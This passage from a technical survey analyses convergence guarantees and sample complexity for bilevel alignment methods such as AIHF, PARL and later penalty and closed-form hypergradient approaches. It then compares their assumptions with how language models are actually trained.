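Some lower-level problems also have constraints. A developer might, for instance, impose a hard limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of a penalty. Theorems for such problems usually assume some combination of three conditions at every upper-level point $x$:

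- The gradients of the constraints that the solution touches are linearly independent.
- Every constraint that the solution touches also pushes against it, so its multiplier is positive.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction that the constraints leave open.

Jiang and colleagues show that requiring the conditions at almost every $x$ is a mild assumption. After a tiny random change to the objective and the constraints, the conditions hold, with probability one, for all $x$ outside a set of volume zero. But they also construct problems in which no sufficiently small change makes the conditions hold at every $x$.

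In one of their examples, the lower level finds the point of the unit disc closest to $(x,0)$. The solution is $(x,0)$ for $-1\le x\le 1$ and stays at $(1,0)$ for $x>1$. At $x=1$ the solution is on the edge of the disc but would be the same without the constraint, and it has a kink there as a function of $x$. A small change to the problem can shift the kink but not remove it, since the solution must still move from the inside to the edge somewhere between $x=0$ and $x=2$.

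Hypergradient formulas also become numerically unreliable near the exceptional points. Suppose the lower level maximises $y$ subject to $y\le1$ and $y\le x$, so the solution is the smaller of 1 and $x$. At $x=0.995$ the binding constraint is $y\le x$, and the solution's derivative with respect to $x$ is 1. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01 cannot determine which constraint binds. If it picks $y\le1$, it computes a derivative of 0 and loses the whole lower-level part of the hypergradient. Another standard formula does not require picking a constraint, but it inverts a matrix whose determinant is $|x-1|$, so at $x=0.999$ the inverse can magnify errors a thousandfold.

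When the lower-level loss is not convex, a solution can also split in two. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one coordinate of the solution is zero until $x$ reaches $1/6$. Beyond that point, zero becomes a local maximum and two new minima move apart, reaching $\pm0.77$ by $x=0.17$. The loss has no curvature at the split, so the formula would divide by zero there. Just past the split, small errors in $x$ cause large errors in the response.

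An optimiser may also move towards an exceptional point. For example, with the same lower level, whose solution is the smaller of 1 and $x$, and the upper-level loss $x/2-y$, the hyper-objective falls with slope $-\tfrac12$ until $x=1$ and then rises with slope $\tfrac12$. Its minimum is therefore at $x=1$, where the conditions fail. Everywhere else the hypergradient has size $\tfrac12$, so the problem has no $\epsilon$-stationary point for any $\epsilon<\tfrac12$.

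## Rates proved for alignment methods

Alignment problems are easier to analyse than general bi-level problems, because a KL or entropy penalty gives the best policy for each reward in closed form. That formula holds when the policy can be any distribution, and the theorems differ mainly in how they extend the analysis to neural networks. Most of them use $\epsilon$ to bound the squared norm of the hypergradient, and the rates below follow that convention, so $\epsilon=0.01$ means a hypergradient norm of at most 0.1.

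### The guarantee for AIHF

Li and colleagues analyse $K$ rounds of their alternating algorithm, with a reward step size of $\alpha=\alpha_0K^{-s}$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. They prove two bounds:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\big\|\log\pi_{k+1}-\log\pi^*_{\theta_k}\big\|_\infty = O(K^{-1})+O(K^{-s}),$$

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2 = O(K^{-s})+O(K^{s-1})+O(K^{-1}).$$

The first bound is on the policy error, the largest difference in log-probability between the current policy and the best policy for the current reward. The second is on the gradient of the upper-level objective. The reward changes too fast for the policy to track if $s$ is small, and barely changes if $s$ is close to 1. At $s=1/2$ both averages fall as $K^{-1/2}$, so reaching an average squared gradient of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, and halving that value takes four times as many.

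Each round makes a single policy step, which for $\beta=1$ is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_k(s,a)}.$$

Here the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $a$ is the next token. $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected reward, minus the KL penalty, of writing $a$ and then continuing with the current policy. This update is a form of soft policy iteration, and it needs the exact value of every possible next token after every possible partial response. PPO, which Li and colleagues suggest for the policy step, estimates these values from samples and changes the policy a little at a time. The theorem covers neither PPO nor the online DPO that replaced it for the seven-billion-parameter models.

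If a whole response counts as one action, $Q_k$ equals the reward, and a single step gives exactly the best policy for that reward. The policy then never lags behind the reward, so the method reduces to ordinary gradient ascent with noisy gradients. The theorem is mainly useful when the policy chooses token by token.

The proof tracks the lag $e_k$, the largest error in the values $Q_k$ compared with those of the best policy for the current reward. One policy step shrinks this error by at least the discount factor $\gamma<1$, which makes later rewards count for less. One reward update changes the target by at most a constant times $\alpha$. Together these give

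$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + C\alpha,\qquad C=\frac{8L_r^2}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $L_r$ bounds the gradient of the reward model. The lag therefore settles at no more than $C\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose one reward update can shift the values by at most 0.01. The lag is then at most 0.1 for $\gamma=0.9$, but it can reach 10 for $\gamma=0.999$.

Language models need a discount factor close to 1 because the reward usually arrives at the end of the response. After 300 tokens, $\gamma=0.99$ leaves 5% of the reward and $\gamma=0.999$ leaves 74%. To keep the same lag at $\gamma=0.999$ as at $\gamma=0.9$, each update must shift the values a hundred times less.

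The lag biases the reward gradient, so the upper bound on the average squared gradient includes a term proportional to the average lag, along with terms proportional to $\alpha$ and $1/(K\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ proportional to $K^{-1/2}$, all three terms are of order $K^{-1/2}$ or smaller.

Li and colleagues make two assumptions. Assumption 2 bounds the reward model's gradient and requires it to change smoothly with the parameters, which is reasonable for a smooth network with bounded weights. Assumption 1 requires that, under every policy, the process can get from any state to any other and the effect of its starting state fades at a geometric rate. Writing a single response violates this assumption because the text only gets longer, so the process never returns to an earlier state. Starting a new prompt after each response would fix this, unless all responses have the same length, which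 makes the process periodic.

The mismatch matters less than it seems, because the proof uses Assumption 1 to show that similar policies visit similar states, which is true anyway with discounting. If two policies never differ by more than $d$ in the probability they give to any set of next tokens, their discounted distributions over states and tokens differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. Using this bound would also remove a factor of $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ from the constants, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For one prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and responses of ten tokens, that factor is about $3\times10^{23}$. Other work has concentrated on removing the need for exact values, which is harder.

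### Other rates for learning a reward and a policy

PARL reaches an $\epsilon$-accurate point in about $1/\epsilon$ reward updates, but it needs second derivatives, and its analysis doesn't give the number of samples required. Later papers replace the second derivatives or give that number. *Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2025) develops a penalty method. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-Gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) uses the closed form of the best policy. Both analyses are tabular, meaning the policy has a separate entry for every state and action.

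*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to work out how many samples are needed with neural rewards and policies. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) followed with *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses tabular policies again, with a single-loop method that updates the reward, the policy and the value estimates once each per iteration instead of training the policy afresh for every reward.

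Two 2026 papers by Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal have the best rate so far. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* appeared in July, and their paper on a single-loop method (Gaur and colleagues) followed in November. The table omits logarithmic factors, and its entries for PARL and four other papers from 2025 and 2026 come from the summaries in these two papers.

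| Result | Policies covered | Main conditions | What the theorem bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIHF (2024) | Tabular | Exact policy step, mixing states | Squared gradient on fixed data | $\epsilon^{-2}$ reward updates |
| PARL (2024) | Parametrised | Unique best policy, Hessian conditions | Squared gradient | $\epsilon^{-1}$ reward updates |
| Shen, Yang and Chen (2025) | Tabular | Structure of tabular policies | Stationarity of a penalised problem | $\epsilon^{-1}$ reward updates |
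| Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) | Tabular | Entropy penalty | Squared gradient | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples |
| Gaur and colleagues (2024) | Neural | Gradient domination at both levels | Squared gap from the best reward | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples |
| Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) | Parametrised | Uniform PL | Squared gradient | $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) | Tabular | PL and Hessian conditions | Squared gradient at the best iterate | $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples |
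| Saxena and colleagues (2026) | Parametrised | PL, locally isolated solution | Squared gradient, down to a floor | $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples |
| Gaur and colleagues (2026) | Neural, few free coordinates | Strong KL penalty, exact value features | Squared gradient for the best policy near the reference | $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples |

Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by about 11 at a rate of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, 8 at $\epsilon^{-3}$ and 4 at $\epsilon^{-2}$. With all constants set to one, $\epsilon=0.01$ gives $10^7$, $10^6$ and $10^4$ samples, but these are not estimates of a training budget. The count in the November theorem is of individual transitions, which for a language model are tokens, and $10^4$ tokens make only about 33 responses of 300 tokens.

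The rates also bound different quantities. AIHF's theorem concerns the fit to existing demonstrations and pairs, whereas PARL and the methods that build on it minimise a preference loss on pairs that the policy itself generates. A bound at the best iterate applies to some point along the run, but a developer may not be able to tell which. The 2024 result of Gaur and colleagues bounds the distance from the best possible reward at the end of the run, which is a much stronger guarantee than a small gradient but requires a much stronger assumption.

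### Where the penalty methods need gradient domination

The 2024 paper makes that assumption at the upper level. For the hyper-objective $\Phi$, which it maximises, it requires

$$\|\nabla\Phi(\phi)\| \ge \sqrt{\mu_1}\,\big(\Phi^*-\Phi(\phi)\big)$$

for every setting $\phi$ of the reward parameters, where $\Phi^*$ is the maximum. Gaur and colleagues call this weak gradient domination. It is weaker than PL near the optimum, because PL bounds the squared gradient by the gap and this condition bounds it by the squared gap. At a gap of 0.01, PL requires a squared gradient of at least $0.02\mu$, but weak gradient domination requires only $0.0001\mu_1$.

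Either condition makes every stationary point of the hyper-objective a global optimum, which is a strong assumption for a neural reward model. The assumption fails in the softmax example from the previous section. As the weight on the right source shrinks to zero, the hypergradient also shrinks to zero while the loss stays high, so no positive constant satisfies it.

The 2024 paper assumes the same condition for the lower-level return combined with a small multiple of the upper-level objective. It derives a similar property for the lower-level return alone from conditions on the policy network, but with an error term that does not vanish. Gradient domination therefore appears in three places.

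Descriptions of the 2025 paper's PL assumption differ. The November 2026 paper describes it as a uniform PL condition on the lower level. Saxena and colleagues' comparison table lists PL on the upper-level objective, but elsewhere they say more precisely that earlier penalty methods impose it on an objective that combines the two levels. This is consistent with the November paper, because a uniform PL condition covers both the combined objective and the lower level alone. PL on the hyper-objective would be a different assumption, and a theorem that guarantees only a small gradient does not obviously require it.

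The 2024 bound is also limited by another error term, $m^{-1/6}D^7$, where $m$ is the width and $D$ the depth of the critic, the network that estimates values. At a depth of 2, reducing this term to 0.01 takes a width of about $4\times10^{24}$, ignoring constants. The $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ rate covers only the number of samples, not the width required.

### Why the earlier rates are higher

The 2024 and 2025 papers use the penalty method, which compares the trained policy with one perturbed by a small multiple $c$ of the upper-level objective and divides the difference by $c$. In the 2025 analysis, the squared bias is of order $c^2$ and the sampling noise is of order $1/(c^2n)$, where $n$ is the number of samples per reward update. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ therefore takes $c^2=\epsilon$ and $n=\epsilon^{-2}$. With $\epsilon^{-1}$ reward updates, the total is $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples.

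Gu and colleagues proved a lower bound for methods with fresh random gradients that, in the same units, is also $\epsilon^{-3}$. Their problems differ from those in reinforcement learning, so the bound does not show that the 2025 rate was optimal for its class. It does suggest that a faster method has to use additional structure, and the two results from 2026 use different kinds.

### Avoiding the division with a closed form

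Saxena and colleagues do not perturb the policy at all. Their lower level maximises reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy. The best policy then satisfies $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau$, where $Q$ is the value of writing $a$ in state $s$ and $V$ is the value of the state before that choice. Differentiating with respect to the reward parameters gives

$$\nabla\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{W(s,a)-U(s)}{\tau}.$$

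$W$ is the expected discounted sum of future reward gradients once $a$ has been chosen, and $U$ is the same expectation before $a$ is chosen. Both satisfy the same recursion as ordinary values, with the reward gradient in place of the reward, so standard methods for learning values can estimate them. These estimates replace the inverse Hessian in PARL's hypergradient. If a whole response is one action, $W-U$ is the reward gradient at that response minus the average reward gradient over the policy's responses, as in AIHF's gradient.

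The method never divides by a small number, so its noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs $\epsilon^{-1}$ reward updates with batches of order $\epsilon^{-1}$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 100 updates with batches of 100, or 10,000 samples.

The method is hard to scale despite its rate, because $W$ and $U$ have one component for every reward parameter. For the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model in the AIHF experiments, each value of $W$ or $U$ would be a vector of 1.4 billion numbers, or 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Treating a response as one action avoids the problem, because sampled reward gradients can then replace the learned vectors.

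The bound also includes terms that do not shrink with more samples. One comes from errors in the estimated values, and others from policies that cannot represent the closed-form solution. If these terms add up to 0.05, the theorem cannot guarantee a squared gradient below about 0.05. Saxena and colleagues allow the lower level to have several solutions, and present this as removing the uniqueness assumption, but they require the selected solution to be isolated from its neighbours. Their proof bounds the distance to it through a growth condition that they define for functions with a unique minimiser.

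### Shared trajectories

The November method keeps the perturbation but samples differently. Suppose a policy produces response A with probability $0.5$ and a perturbed policy produces it with probability $0.5+c$. The quantity to estimate is the change in A's probability divided by $c$, which is 1.

One approach draws a response from each policy, scores 1 for A and 0 for B, subtracts the scores and divides by $c$. The variance of this estimate is $0.5/c^2-1$, which is 49 for $c=0.1$ and 4,999 for $c=0.01$. The other approach draws a single response from the original policy and uses it for both. To correct for the perturbed policy, it multiplies the score by the response's probability under the perturbed policy divided by its probability under the original. This ratio is $1+2c$ for response A, so the scores differ by $2c$ and the estimate is 2. For response B the estimate is 0. The estimate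 therefore has mean 1 and variance 1 for every $c$. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 at $c=0.01$ takes about 500,000 pairs of separate draws or 100 shared draws.

The probability ratios multiply from token to token, so the variance grows with the length of the response, but it does not grow as $c$ shrinks. Gaur and colleagues can therefore set $c^2$ proportional to $\epsilon$ and keep the batch nearly constant. They use step sizes proportional to $\epsilon$ and run $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations, which gives the total of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples.

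Shared sampling does not remove errors in the critics. If the critics for the two policies are each off by 0.1 and $c=0.1$, their difference divided by $c$ can be off by as much as 2. The method trains both critics on the same transitions and parametrises the second by its distance from the first. Gaur and colleagues prove that the difference between the errors then shrinks in proportion to $c$, so dividing by $c$ does not make the error grow as $c$ gets smaller.

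One experiment tested the rate on a small constructed problem with a continuous state, two actions and a hypergradient that could be computed accurately. Over ten runs, the average squared gradient fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples, as $\epsilon^{-2}$ implies. On a simulated walking task, the method earned a higher average return over five runs than an adapted version of the 2025 method. Neither experiment used a language model.

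### Lower levels with constraints

A developer may want the policy to maximise a reward while keeping some expected cost, such as harm, within a budget. The upper level could then learn both the reward and the cost from preferences. The constrained solution can jump or split as the upper-level variables change, so the hypergradient may not exist. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, avoid this by redefining the hyper-objective as the upper-level loss of the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns, averaged over the randomness of training. This is closer to practice than the other definitions, since developers use the policy that training returns, not an exact optimum.

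To differentiate this average, the algorithm adds randomness to the rewards. It replaces a reward $a$ between $-A$ and $A$ with $2A$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{a}{4A}$ and with $-2A$ otherwise. For $a=0.5$ and $A=1$, training uses 2 with probability 62.5% and $-2$ with probability 37.5%, which average 0.5. The algorithm replaces the constraint values in the same way. The upper-level variables now affect training only through these known probabilities. The hypergradient can therefore be obtained from the derivatives of the log-probabilities, summed over every draw in the training run, without differentiating through the training steps.

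The sum gets noisier as training gets longer. Bringing the policy within $\delta$ of the best reward and of satisfying the constraint takes on the order of $\delta^{-2}$ steps. This factor enters three times, through the length of each run, the smoothness of the hyper-objective and the variance of its gradient, for a total of $\delta^{-6}\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. With $\delta=\epsilon=0.01$ that is $10^{16}$, and relaxing $\delta$ to 0.1 reduces it to $10^{10}$. The constraint holds only on average, so runs that satisfy it comfortably can offset runs that violate it.

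Like the July theorem of Saxena and colleagues, this one has an error floor if the policy network is not flexible enough. It also requires that, for every setting of the upper-level variables, some policy satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin. A learned cost model could break that condition by giving every response a high cost.

### Unreliable labels

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal's guarantee for oracle-robust alignment covers a single-level problem, because SAIL's substitution has already removed the lower level. The remaining difficulty is the robustness penalty, which is proportional to the absolute value of the policy's preference gap $h_\theta$ relative to the reference. The absolute value has a kink at zero. Its slope is still 1 at a gap of 0.001, so the ordinary gradient need not become small as the policy approaches a solution at the kink. Theorists usually bound the gradient of a slightly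 smoothed version of such losses instead.

The penalty pushes the policy towards the kink, as it did in the earlier experiment, so a stationary point of the robust loss can be a policy that has learned almost nothing.

### How the assumptions compare with language-model training

Some of the assumptions suit language models well. The vocabulary is finite, developers can draw a random prompt when a theorem requires a fresh starting state, and the transitions are known because the next state is the current text plus one token. Developers can also bound the rewards by clipping them.

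Tabular policies differ most clearly from real language models. They store a separate entry for every possible text, so they cannot generalise from one prompt to another. The table would also be enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion two-token texts. The tabular rates are informative about the structure of the nested problem, but not about training a network.

The usual problem with neural policies is that some changes to their parameters don't affect their output. An attention layer, a standard component of language models, scores pairs of tokens by multiplying the outputs of a query matrix and a key matrix. In the standard design, multiplying the query matrix by any positive number and dividing the key matrix by the same number leaves every score unchanged. The best parameters therefore form a continuous curve instead of an isolated point, which violates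 the condition of Saxena and colleagues that the Hessian be invertible at the solution.

It also contradicts a condition called Fisher non-degeneracy, which Gaur and colleagues assumed in 2024 and Saxena and Aggarwal assume for the constrained problem. The condition requires that moving the parameters in any direction changes the policy's probabilities at some minimum rate. But the probabilities do not change at all when the query and key matrices change in ways that cancel out.

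The November theorem handles redundant directions better. Gaur and colleagues let the network vary only through a fixed number of coordinates and require each direction in them to change the policy at the starting point. A developer could choose coordinates that leave out the redundant directions. The algorithm tests the condition on a sample of starting states before training and returns the initial reward if the test fails. It also stops if the policies leave the region where the proof applies. The theorem bounds the probability of either failure by $\epsilon$.

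In exchange, the KL penalty must be strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the reward objective, and the best policy must stay well inside a small neighbourhood of the reference. In the first section's example with two responses, a penalty of $\beta=10$ moved the policy only from 50% to 52%, so a guarantee that requires a strong penalty may cover only mild tuning. Gaur and colleagues verify their conditions for the constructed problem with two actions, where they can calculate the thresholds.

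Their condition on the critic is also demanding, because a fixed set of features must represent the exact values for every reward and every policy in the neighbourhood. For a language model, those values are the expected final scores of unfinished responses, and no known short list of features captures them exactly.

### Labels as samples

In the theorems that follow PARL, some samples are labelled preference pairs, and each iteration needs new pairs from the current policy. At $\epsilon=0.01$ with constants set to one, the method of Saxena and colleagues needs 10,000 labelled pairs, all for the reward updates. The 2024 method needs about 100,000 because its second policy also trains on the preference loss. It makes 10 reward updates, each with 100 policy steps, and labels 100 pairs at every step. The November method uses a fixed number of labelled pairs in each of 10,000 iterations. At Lambert's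 figure of a dollar or more per human label, these runs would cost at least \$10,000 to \$100,000, and the true constants could raise that considerably.

For the constrained method with a Bradley–Terry loss, the number of labels is of the same order as the total number of samples, so even $\delta=0.1$ leads to about $10^{10}$ labels. Only an AI labeller could supply that many, and the hyper-objective would then measure agreement with the labeller instead of with people.

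AIHF's theorem does not require new labels. Each round draws one preference pair, one demonstration and one response from the policy, so 10,000 rounds would go through a set of 5,000 pairs twice. As with a reused trusted set, the guarantee then covers the loss on those 5,000 pairs rather than on people's preferences in general.
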